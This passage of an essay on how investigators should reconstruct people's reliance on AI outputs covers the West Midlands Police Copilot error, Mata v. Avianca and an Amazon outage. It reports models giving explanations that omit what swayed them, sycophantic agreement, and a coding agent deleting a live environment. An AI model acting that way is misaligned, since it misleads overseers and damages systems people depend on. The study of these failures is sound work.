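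One line of the original summary, "One employer", probably survived, and it is more informative than the re-runs. It conflicts with all 30 new summaries, so either the original was an unusual output or the re-run conditions were slightly different. The report should include every run. An investigator who ran the system 100 times and printed only the one summary that left out the job would mislead readers in the other direction.

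### Asking the model why

If investigators ask the AI system why it left out the job, it will almost certainly give a sensible answer. They can't treat that answer as a record of the old process, because it is a new output. In a new conversation, the system usually has no access to the summary it is explaining. The AI Weirdness blog post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes asking ChatGPT about a conversation that never took place, in which it had supposedly urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. The post warns against reading anything into the chatbot's apologies and explanations.

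A model that can still read the original text can do better, but Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, explains why this may not be enough. The model computes its explanation afterwards, starting from the answer it gave, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh tested this by giving small language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. Further experiments on the models' internal workings did not settle whether the explanations had used the expert's opinion without mentioning it.

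Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text written by people but had to develop its own way of doing them.

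The investigator's question can also influence the model's answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, among the reasons to doubt models' explanations of themselves. For example, asking "Why did you leave out the second job?" tells the model that it left the job out, and the model may simply agree.

However, some evidence suggests that models' explanations can help predict their answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to judge cases, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted the first model's answer in a similar case, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that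 had given the same answer, so models apparently have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

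Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help predict similar answers, not whether they establish what happened on one occasion. An investigator can likewise use a model's explanation to suggest a test. If the explanation for the omission is that the letter was near the end of a long file, the supplier can move the letter to page 2 and see whether the summaries change. The explanation should not go into the table of events.

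### What she was trying to do

In Dekker's fourth step, the investigator works out which of the available information the person saw and how they interpreted it. The person's goals are often the easiest place to start, because they follow from the stage of the work. In a benefits renewal, the normal task is to find out whether anything has changed since the last review. The investigator can also look at what colleagues were doing and what they expected of the person.

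Organisations rarely write down which goal matters most, so Dekker suggests looking at how they reacted to earlier incidents. The investigator could find out whether managers had ever questioned a caseworker for closing too few claims, and whether anyone had ever praised one for finding a letter.

Where people look depends on both what they know and what they want. If the caseworker wanted to know whether anything had changed, and believed that the summary would report any change, she had reason to read the employment line but no particular reason to open the correspondence folder. Something striking, such as a red marker on a new letter, can still draw attention despite what a person expects, but a letter count that the folder always displays probably would not.

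People also tend to make one of two mistakes when a situation keeps changing. They may revise their view with every new detail and fall behind, or stick to one view while the evidence against it builds up. The caseworker spent three minutes with one summary and had little opportunity to make either mistake. Someone who spends an afternoon with a chatbot could make both, so the investigator should compare what the person wrote at different points in the conversation.

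### Interviewing

The records cannot establish what she believed about the summary, so investigators have to ask her. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes an interview technique, the critical decision method, that grew out of studies of fire commanders. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents the method as an extension of J. C. Flanagan's 1954 method for studying critical incidents.

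The interviewer first asks for a short account of the whole incident and avoids interrupting. Klein and MacGregor found that this made the interviewer a listener instead of an interrogator, and that people cooperated better. The interviewer then goes through the incident again to build a timeline, which helps resolve inconsistencies and can bring back details. The interviewer asks specific questions only after building the timeline, focusing on the points where the person's view of the situation changed or where someone might have acted differently. Interviewers ask what the person saw or heard, what they were trying to achieve, whether the case reminded them of an earlier one, and what extra information they would have liked.

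The fire commanders rarely weighed one option against another. They recognised a fire as a familiar type, thought of the usual response and used it unless they could see a problem. If caseworkers handle renewals the same way, asking the caseworker "What alternatives did you consider?" may lead her to invent some. A better question is "What made this look like a straightforward renewal?", which repeats a phrase she used at 14:04.

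Roe (2024), in *Local rationality questions*, has compiled a table of about 25 interview questions for this purpose, drawing on Dekker, Klein and others. It appears on the website of England's Maternity and Newborn Safety Investigations programme. The questions are meant for health care, but they need little adaptation:

| Roe's topic | A version for the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Situation | If a colleague had asked you about this claim at 14:04, what would you have told them? |
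| Decision making | What information did you use, and how did you get it? |
| Preparedness | What guidance did you have on using the summaries? |
| Communication | How did people in your team tell each other about problems with them? |
| Anticipation | What did you expect to happen after you approved the payment? |

Roe advises interviewers not to use the word "mistake" with staff, and to ask what a person was trying to do before they knew the outcome. A few of the questions depend on hindsight, such as the one about what training or information might have helped. These are useful for preventing another overpayment, but they should come last, because asking them earlier would encourage her to think about what went wrong before she has finished describing what happened.

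Screens and files can prompt the caseworker's memory. In a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), David Woods describes interviews in which people comment on a record of their own behaviour, such as a videotape. He also warns against letting people analyse their own mental processes. The caseworker could sit at her usual screen with the claim open and describe where she looked and what she did next. Any example summary the interviewer shows her should come from another claim rather than the 30 re-runs, because she might later remember a re-run as the summary she originally saw.

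### What people remember of work with AI

Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents from the previous three months, but their impression from interviews was that people still remembered critical incidents quite well after a year or more. They reasonably explained this by noting that lives were sometimes at stake and that people had thought about and discussed the events since. By contrast, the caseworker had no reason to think about a three-minute renewal again until the overpayment came to light.

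She may say, "I don't remember this one, but I normally read the employment line first." The interviewer should record that as evidence of her routine, not as a memory of what she did at 14:03. It is useful because investigators can check it against the access log and her other decision notes.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) summarises a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson in which people gave plausible but false reasons for preferring one item to another. An investigator who distrusts a chatbot's explanation of itself should therefore be careful with a person's explanation too. But the person was there and may remember particular events, such as a phone call or a puzzling figure, that other records can confirm. It is therefore safer to ask what she saw and did than why she did it.

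Another problem is that people forget which parts of their work came from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and to write a sentence about each. The participants used a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences. A week later, the researchers showed them the sentences, mixed with new ones, and asked where each idea and sentence had come from.

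Participants were worst at naming the source of an idea when they had mixed their own work with the chatbot's. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of naming the source correctly were 95% lower than for work done entirely alone. If the participant had supplied the idea and the chatbot had helped with the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. For example, someone who is right nine times out of ten about their unaided work (odds of 9 to 1) would be right about 31% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second.

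People also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. The tasks had no consequences, and people may remember more about work that matters to them. But the caseworker's note also mixes AI text with her own, since she pasted one line and wrote the rest. If an interviewer asks her weeks later whether the summary contained the words "no changes", she may sincerely attribute her own conclusion to the AI. The note's edit history is better evidence on this than her memory.

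Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, mistook an AI paraphrase for another person's words. Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people could tell the AI's work from their own, so their figures don't apply directly to his case. The results still suggest that an investigator should not expect him to know exactly when the paraphrase entered his notes.

### Comparing her with her peers

The investigator can give the same summary to other people to learn whether they would have relied on it. Woods, in Klein's collection, describes a simple version in which other experts in the same work review the records and help establish what the person intended. An experienced caseworker could read the table of events up to 14:04 and explain what the person was probably trying to do.

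A more demanding version puts colleagues in her position. The investigator chooses caseworkers with similar training and similar experience with the tool, and gives each a set of ordinary renewals to process at the normal pace. One of the renewals is this claim, with a summary that leaves out the second job. Nobody tells them about the overpayment. The investigator then counts how many approve the payment without opening the letter. Watching them is better than asking "Would you have opened it?", since most people would probably say yes.

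The peers must not know the outcome, because that knowledge can change their decisions. In another chapter of Klein's collection, Christensen-Szalanski calculates that if hindsight raises people's estimate of a risk by 0.46 standard deviations, up to 18% of them will change their decision. The effect is largest where opinion would be evenly divided without hindsight, and small where nearly everyone would make the same decision. If an investigator told the peers about the overpayment, up to about one in five of them might therefore switch from approving the payment to checking the file.

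Suppose that 9 of 12 peers (75%) approve the payment without opening the letter. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 95%, but the investigator can safely conclude that relying on the summary was common and that the explanation should focus on conditions the caseworkers share. The true rate may be higher than 75%, because people tend to take more care when they know someone is studying their work.

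If only 1 out of 12 approves it, the investigator should look for something the caseworker had and the others lacked. She may have learned the job from someone who never opened letters, or seen a longer run of correct summaries. Her decision could still have made sense to her, but an explanation that applies equally to the other eleven, such as "the tool was usually right", is not enough.

Investigators can't unlearn the outcome. Christensen-Szalanski recalculated the results of one experiment and found that a group discussion before people gave their estimates had cut hindsight bias to as little as a sixth of its original size. He warns that differences between small studies are often due to chance, so a team should treat discussion as an easy precaution but not rely on it to remove the bias.

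### From events to concepts

In the fifth step, the investigator describes the same sequence of events again in psychological terms. Dekker wants each concept linked to specific entries in the original record. For example, the investigator might conclude that the caseworker's expectation directed her attention to the summary, and that the letter was available but not observable to her. The evidence would be that she pasted the employment line at 14:03, called the claim straightforward at 14:04, and explained in the interview that she expected the summary to report any change.

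The weak form of automation bias also fits the record, since she never opened the letter. The term adds little to the explanation by itself, but the investigator can use it to find research on what makes people more or less likely to look. No entry in the table corresponds to "complacency", so the investigator should leave it out unless evidence for it turns up.

Dekker also wants this step because the details of one workplace mean little to people in another. The fact that "she did not open page 31" matters mainly to one benefits office. The more general description, "she treated a text made from a source as if it were the source", also fits what Edwards did, and a hospital where doctors read AI summaries of patients' records could learn from either case.

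### Confidence, gaps and anomalies

An account written in smooth prose can make a guess look as solid as a log entry. The simplest remedy is to list the main statements separately, with the evidence for each:

| Statement | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| She did not open the letter | Access log | High |
| The summary listed one employer | Line pasted into her note | High |
| No other part of the summary mentioned the second job | Her account, and her message at 14:04 | Moderate |
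| She expected the summary to report any change | Her account, and her habits in other claims | Moderate |
| How much of the summary she read | None | Unknown |

The last row matters as much as the others because, if the report leaves it out, readers will probably assume she either read the whole summary or skimmed it, depending on what they already think of her.

Woods regards every reconstruction as a fictional story, in which things may have happened "as if" the story were true. Investigators can be more confident in a reconstruction if it coherently accounts for all the known data, and a critical factor is "identifying and resolving all anomalies in a potential interpretation". Any reconstruction remains tentative, because new evidence may not fit it.

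Suppose the access log shows that the caseworker opened letters in two other renewals the week before. This doesn't fit the explanation that she trusted the summaries completely. Her notes on both of those claims include a line pasted from the summary that mentions a letter. The better explanation is that she opened letters when a summary mentioned them, and the summary for this claim apparently didn't.

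The standard is easy to meet when little evidence survives. If a summary was deleted and the person remembers nothing, very few facts could contradict the account. Investigators should therefore state how many independent records the account had to fit and what evidence could still overturn it.

The investigator still has to explain why all 30 re-runs mentioned the second job. Before putting this down to chance, the investigator checks the office's scanning system. The letter arrived that morning, and staff could open an image of it by noon, but the software that turns images into text for the AI did not process it until the evening. The summary at 14:02 could not have included the letter, so the supplier's re-runs, which used the complete file, did not match the original conditions.

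This discovery changes the technical explanation completely, and the office now needs to warn staff when documents are waiting for processing. It changes the account of the caseworker very little, because her screen displayed the same summary whatever had caused the omission, and nothing on it showed whether the AI had read the whole file.

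## What have real investigations of reliance on AI established?

Few inquiries into reliance on AI have published enough evidence for outsiders to check their explanations. The fullest so far concerns a police report written for a football match in Birmingham. The report mentioned an earlier match that never took place.

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Serious disorder had surrounded Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. West Midlands Police expected large protests in Birmingham and had intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves. On 16 October, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which includes the council, the police and other bodies, followed the police's preferred option and advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets. After a national outcry, the group's chair asked the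 police to set out their information in writing, and they presented a report on 24 October. The report listed a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's last in the UK, but the two clubs had never played each other.

The home secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine the force's assessment, and the inspectorate's head gave his preliminary views on 14 January 2026. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of several meetings. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, questioned the police twice before publishing its conclusions on 22 February in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

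### How the invented match reached the report

In a letter to the MPs, Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, wrote that the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot on 5 September to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the silver commander the same day (Guildford, 2026). In a British police operation, the gold commander sets the strategy and the silver commander turns it into a plan. The silver commander noted the match in his plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager told the first meeting chaired at gold level about the match, and it later went into the document for the advisory group.

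The false match was therefore in police plans almost six weeks before the group gave its advice on 16 October, although the written report that exposed it came eight days after the advice, on 24 October. Accounts of the case often confuse these dates. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates alleged misconduct by police, wrote in August 2026 that the 24 October report "underpinned the decision". The JC, a Jewish newspaper, placed the decision to use AI on 16 October. The report came too late to influence the original advice. It could influence only the group's second look at the question, which the chair had promised would be a fresh one.

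The group had probably not heard of the West Ham match before it gave its advice. Cooke's team reviewed recordings of the police's oral briefings on 7 and 16 October. They found that the 7 October briefing was materially accurate, apart from a detail about burning flags, and that the 16 October briefing contained none of the new errors that appeared in the written report. Cooke nevertheless thought that the inaccuracies would "of course" have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation. The silver commander's plan supports his view for the West Ham match, but his letter cites no such record for the other errors.

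It is also unclear how the match could have strengthened the case against the fans, since the sentence mentioned no disorder. Planners usually want to know about earlier matches so that they can speak to the police who handled them. Cooke describes such conversations as normal practice for international fixtures, but found that the force spoke only to the Dutch police. The error survived partly because nobody called the police in London about the West Ham match, which would have exposed it at once.

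The passage's wording gave readers no reason to doubt it. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, read it aloud to MPs on the Home Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025). It included the date, the competition and the claim that the match was Maccabi's last competitive appearance in the UK. It was also partly true, because West Ham did play a European home match that day, against the Greek club Olympiacos.

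Checking a fixture list takes a minute or two, so by the earlier rule the check was worthwhile unless an error seemed very unlikely or hardly mattered. In early September an error may have hardly mattered, because the force was planning to admit the fans and the match was only background. By 24 October an error would have done far more harm, because the same sentence was in a document meant to support a decision that the prime minister had publicly called wrong. But by then the sentence was seven weeks old and was in the silver commander's own plan, and he had received it from an intelligence manager, whose job was to supply reliable information.

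This account of the silver commander is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish it. That evidence does not include the manager's question or Copilot's answer, and it does not show whether the answer cited sources or whether the manager opened any. It is also not public whether the email named Copilot, which would determine whether the commander knowingly relied on an AI output or relied on a colleague. Some of the missing evidence probably survives. The email may contain part of the answer word for word, and Cooke's team had recordings and documents from four gold meetings, starting with the one on 17 September.

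### "We do not use AI"

The force twice gave MPs the wrong origin for the match. On 1 December, Guildford attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he said an officer had found nothing in football intelligence systems and then "basically Googled". The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) quotes him as blaming "one individual doing one Google search".

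One of Cooke's interviewees contradicted this "in clear terms", saying that the match came from Copilot and was an AI hallucination. Guildford wrote that he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January, three days after his second appearance, and he corrected his evidence on 12 January. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it. It understood that people inside the force had disclosed the use of AI by 6 January, but that nobody had told him. It also criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because MPs had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier.

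Guildford's letter of 15 January offers a less obvious explanation. It describes two searches, one by a dedicated football officer using Google and the other by the intelligence manager using Copilot. Guildford's account to MPs may have fairly described the first. Someone who gets a believable answer about where a false statement came from has little reason to keep asking. The email of 5 September could have settled the question at any time, and Guildford gave MPs its date within a week of learning about Copilot.

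The word "search" may have added to the confusion. Guildford's letter refers to a "Co Pilot search", Cooke calls Copilot a "search tool", and the IOPC writes of "AI searches". If the staff used the same word, one of them could honestly have reported that the match came from an online search, and a listener would naturally have thought of Google. Staff who call the tool a search may also expect it to find records, as the VA leaders' comparison with search engines suggested. Nobody has published what the intelligence manager expected of Copilot.

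It is also unclear how the force's rules applied. According to The JC, an assistant chief constable, Matt Welsted, told an ethics panel on 17 September that the force had a written policy on who could use Copilot and for what. He said that the force was still analysing training, which would be expensive to give to all officers, and that the tool was for office-based support staff, not frontline officers. An intelligence manager sounds like one of the staff meant to have it. But the committee saw evidence suggesting that the manager's use was unauthorised, and it did not say which rule the use broke or whether the manager knew that rule.

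### The meeting that nobody recorded

Police commanders put much more weight on an online meeting of 1 October than on the West Ham match. At the meeting, Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson, who led the force's football unit, spoke to Dutch commanders about the disorder in Amsterdam. Until then, the force's plans had reflected what Cooke calls a genuine desire to accommodate the Maccabi fans. In a review, the national football policing unit called the force's assessment of events in Amsterdam the "tipping point".

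Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police said, because no one recorded the meeting and the surviving documents and interviews disagree. Wilkinson took notes by hand, typed them into an email on 9 October and did not keep the originals. Asked why there were no minutes, he told the Home Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that he had been talking to trusted professional peers, as he often had before large operations, so that they would be honest and candid about their experience. That is a sensible reason to keep a conversation informal, but a weaker reason to discard the only notes of one that had changed the force's policy.

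The date of the email may matter, because on 9 October the advisory group's chair also asked the force for a clearer rationale. The two may be unconnected. But if Wilkinson typed up his notes in response to the request, he was writing for someone who wanted a justification, which could have influenced what he included.

Wilkinson discarded his notes, but many of his colleagues apparently kept poor records too, so an explanation that stops with him would be incomplete. Cooke found no evidence that officers had made notes at the time for several key documents. Joyce (2026), in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, found that poor record keeping was a common root cause of many weaknesses that auditors identified in the force and its oversight body, though her team did not audit this operation.

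Without the notes, it is hard to tell which errors in the report came from AI. These are five of the eight that Cooke lists:

| Statement in the police report | What the inspectors found | Known origin |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The match never took place | Copilot |
| The Amsterdam match required 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 | An assumption, Guildford told MPs |
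| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal | Not public |
| Maccabi fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One official Dutch report mentions a single assault on one driver | Not public |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Not public |

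The committee saw confidential evidence that "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, but did not identify them individually, so AI may have supplied several of the statements whose origin is not public. People could also produce errors of the same kind without AI, as with the figure of 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. West Midlands Police's own records put the number at about 2,000. The Dutch commanders recalled telling the force that they understood 5,000 officers had worked at an Israeli national team match in Paris, so someone probably attached the Paris figure to Amsterdam.

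The statement about the river matters most because it reversed the roles in the incident. The force had assessed the official Dutch reports, which record the incident correctly. If Copilot produced the reversed version, accepting it was automation bias, since those reports contradicted it. If an officer misheard the Dutch commanders or misremembered the reports, AI played no part in the error. These explanations call for different remedies, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which is correct.

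Cooke also found that the force had not passed all the information in the report through its dedicated intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. As a result, he wrote, nobody properly validated the material. That may well explain how the claims about the river and the taxi drivers got into the report. It is a less convincing explanation for the West Ham match, which came from the intelligence manager and which senior officers had heard about at a formal meeting. Wilkinson told MPs that information becomes intelligence only after someone has assessed it. A Copilot answer in an email from the intelligence manager could easily have looked like information that someone had already assessed.

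### Does "confirmation bias" explain the errors?

Cooke's main conclusion was that confirmation bias had influenced both the content and the strength of the police's assessments. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. The inspectorate made this finding the headline of its announcement, and the MPs adopted it.

The direction of the errors supports it. Apart from the West Ham match, Cooke lists seven inaccurate statements, and all seven made the disorder look worse or the fans look more dangerous. If each error had been equally likely to exaggerate or play down the problem, the chance of all seven exaggerating it would be one in 128. The true chance is higher, because the statements shared authors and sources and Cooke was giving examples. Still, carelessness alone would probably have produced a more mixed set.

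Confirmation bias may explain why the police exaggerated what happened in Amsterdam, but it can hardly explain the one error that we know came from AI. Confirmation bias needs an existing belief to confirm. At the time of the Copilot search, the force was still planning to admit the fans, and it changed its position only after the meeting of 1 October. The West Ham match also did not support any particular view of the fans' behaviour.

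Cooke found the oral briefings of 7 and 16 October largely accurate. He found the inaccuracies in two written documents, the gold commander's letter of 10 October and the report of 24 October, which the police wrote after the chair had asked them for a fuller justification. An officer assessing a risk looks for anything relevant, while one defending the force's existing assessment looks for support. The Home Affairs Committee came close to this explanation when it wrote that the advisory group had given the police an opportunity to "further harden their evidence". The pattern does not prove the explanation, because written documents also contain more detail, and so more room for mistakes, and different officers gave some of the briefings.

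Other circumstances limited what the police heard. The only other police force they consulted was the Dutch. They spoke to the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity, but approached local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban, partly because the advisory group had brought its meeting forward at Aston Villa's request. The force also cited the Jewish holy days as a reason for the delay, which Cooke did not accept. Few people were in a position to object, so even open-minded officers would have heard little contrary evidence.

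Trust between colleagues may have mattered as much as any belief about the fans. In West Midlands Police's *CC Letter to Sarah Jones MP* (2025), Guildford, the chief constable, assured the policing minister that he had spoken to Wilkinson at length and was satisfied that his account of the Dutch meeting was reliable. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, quoted to MPs at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the police version, but said in the same session that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. He apparently did not treat the report as a reason to doubt Guildford.

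"Confirmation bias" fairly describes the later documents but doesn't explain them. Cooke supplies much of the missing explanation under other headings, such as community engagement and command structure. Some of the judgements in his letter depend on hindsight, such as that the force "could and should have prepared more effectively" and had failed to foresee "predictable repercussions", though he said his views were preliminary. The MPs were more open about the missing explanation: "It is difficult to pinpoint exactly why this inaccurate narrative took hold". They added that the force had clearly failed to do basic due diligence, which is true but doesn't explain why it didn't check.

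### What the police did next, and the conduct investigation

The force quickly restricted the tool. According to The JC, its acting chief constable, Scott Green, suspended Copilot "until further notice" and promised bespoke training. By August, the force had barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct* (2026). A ban would have prevented the error about the West Ham match and perhaps some of the statements about Amsterdam. It would not have stopped anyone from mistakenly reporting that 5,000 officers deployed in Paris had been deployed in the Netherlands.

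The IOPC opened its investigation on 19 January 2026 to establish whether anyone had a case to answer for misconduct. On 26 August it announced that it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, including emails, messages and intelligence research, and had served notices on Guildford, three serving officers and a member of staff. It said there was an indication that Guildford, one senior officer and the staff member might have committed gross misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings.

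That allegation assumes that the staff member knew, or ought to have known, that the information was wrong. The investigators probably have the email, the messages around it and perhaps the Copilot conversation, so they may be able to show when this person first had a reason to doubt the information. But the IOPC has to decide whether anyone should face a disciplinary meeting or hearing, and it can do so without explaining why Copilot's answer looked right on 5 September. It stressed that a notice does not mean proceedings will follow, and it does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

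### A lawyer and two judges

Courts have produced better evidence of what a person thought an AI tool was. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline over an injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and in March 2023 his firm filed a brief that cited several cases that did not exist. Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan questioned Schwartz under oath at a hearing and published his findings that June.

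Schwartz testified that he had taken ChatGPT to be, "like, a super search engine", and could not imagine that it would invent cases. His firm normally worked in state courts, and its research database gave limited access to federal decisions. He had also tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. This was a reasonable question for someone with his idea of the tool. He submitted images of the conversation, which matter because he could not later have changed his account of his beliefs about the tool without contradicting them.

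The explanation fits March much better than April. By April, Avianca's lawyers had told the court that they could not find the cases, and Judge Castel had ordered the firm to produce them. Schwartz had looked for one without success and supposed that it was unpublished or hard to obtain. The firm filed texts that ChatGPT had generated. Castel concluded that Schwartz and the colleague who signed the filings had acted in bad faith, partly because they had avoided facts that pointed to the truth, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty. He also observed that the case would have looked very different if they had admitted the problem in March. The testimony cannot establish how far Schwartz still believed in the cases by late April.

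The evidence about two federal judges is much thinner. In October 2025, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi answered questions from Senator Chuck Grassley about error-filled rulings they had withdrawn that summer. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the policy of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft an order. Each said the draft had gone out before the usual review.

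The judges' letters identify the tools the staff used and the safeguard that failed, but they are the employers' accounts and do not include the prompts, the outputs, or the intern's and clerk's own explanations. It is not known whether either of them thought the output was reliable or saw it as rough material that someone else would check. Expecting a check would have been sensible in an office where someone always did one. An explanation would also have to cover the judges, who issued the rulings under their own names and presumably trusted a process that had worked until then.

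### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one service in Amazon's cloud business had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. Its sources inside the company said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said an engineer's access permissions were broader than they should have been, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It called the involvement of AI a coincidence and said Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

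The two accounts are compatible on the main events, since an agent can choose a destructive step and badly set permissions can let it through. They differ over which of these to call the cause. Amazon's phrase is an error attribution, and it leaves out what an investigator would most want to know about the engineer. It doesn't tell us whether the screen showed the plan to delete the environment before the engineer approved it, or whether the permissions let the agent go ahead without asking. Nor does it tell us whether the agent had already made many similar changes without trouble. The newspaper also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. That target may have made handing over the task look like what the company wanted.

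Amazon could test its claim that the agent's involvement was a coincidence by making the same comparison as the benefits office. It would ask how many engineers with the same permissions, fixing the same fault by hand, would also have deleted the environment. The fewer who would have, the more difference the agent made. Amazon has logs it could use to find out, but it has published none of them. As a remedy, it required a second person to review changes to live systems. That protects against mistakes by both agents and engineers, so it fits a wider explanation than the one Amazon gave.

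### An explanation before the findings

The most serious and least settled case is a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) cited US officials who blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes the targeting system that the US military used, denies that there is any evidence against its software. Judging whether particular people over-relied on AI requires knowing what they had reason to doubt, and nobody has published what the system showed them or what else they saw. If the intelligence was out of date before it entered the system, officers working from paper files might have made the same choice. Ignored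 warnings could show that people had reason for doubt, but an investigator would first have to establish who received them and in what form.

### The crash that investigators could replay

The inquiry into a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, had records that most of these cases lack. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car had stored its sensor data and its software's decisions, and a camera inside had filmed the operator. The National Transportation Safety Board published its report in 2019.

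Investigators could follow the system's perception almost moment by moment from the records it made that night, rather than by re-running it. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her movement history, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left it recognised the danger, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

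The operator told investigators that she had been looking at the system's display, but the video and a streaming service's records suggested that she had been watching a television programme on her phone. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. With only a log of the software, investigators could not have challenged her account.

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also noted that Uber had months earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and that its supervisors rarely looked at the videos that would have revealed operators using their phones. The Board described the underlying problem as automation complacency, which means paying less attention to a machine that usually works. Video of the operator supported this description, since it showed her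 repeatedly glancing down while the car drove itself without incident.

Even so, the recorded data could mislead a reader judging the operator into thinking that she had 5.6 seconds of warning. The software first detected Herzberg that long before the impact, but the operator could not see its changing classifications. The first warning sounded a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg. Until then, the operator could have noticed the danger only by watching the road ahead, and she had stopped watching it.

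## Does saying that a decision made sense excuse it, and can the claim be tested?

The operator of the Uber car in Tempe had reasons for watching her phone. The car usually drove itself without trouble, she was alone in it, and her supervisors rarely looked at the videos. A critic of local rationality could object that people have reasons for everything they do, so finding them explains nothing, or that these reasons excuse her too easily. The critic could also say that an investigator might have invented the reasons, or that Uber's managers had reasons too, which would leave nobody responsible for the death.

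### Is the principle empty?

Dekker argues that what people do has to make sense to them, because "otherwise they would not do it". That seems true of any act. Watching a television programme made sense to the operator, but keeping her eyes on the road would also have made sense to her if she had done that instead. Nobody could have used the principle to predict which she would do.

Psych Safety's *Local Rationality* traces the idea to the philosopher Karl Popper's work from 1963. Popper accepted much of this objection. He thought the claim that people act appropriately to their situation has almost no content of its own and is false as a law about all human conduct. His counterexample was a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there is no space. He kept the claim as a rule for researchers, who should first look for a mistake in their own picture of the situation when someone's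 conduct doesn't fit it.

Dekker's wording also does not cover slips. If a caseworker means to click "refer" but hits the "approve" button beside it, her action did not make sense to her. Benj Edwards's error at Ars Technica may have begun in a similar way, since people don't mistake a paraphrase for a quotation on purpose. The principle can explain only why he then left the note unchecked. EUROCONTROL's weaker wording, that the principle holds "in most cases", allows for slips and is easier to defend.

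Investigators can use the principle to decide what to look for, but the resulting explanation can be wrong. The Tempe investigators could reject the operator's claim that she had been watching the system's display because the recordings contradicted it, without having to decide whether people in general act sensibly. Their own explanation, that she had become complacent after many uneventful trips, could also have been wrong. It would be a poor explanation if she had looked away just as often on her first shifts.

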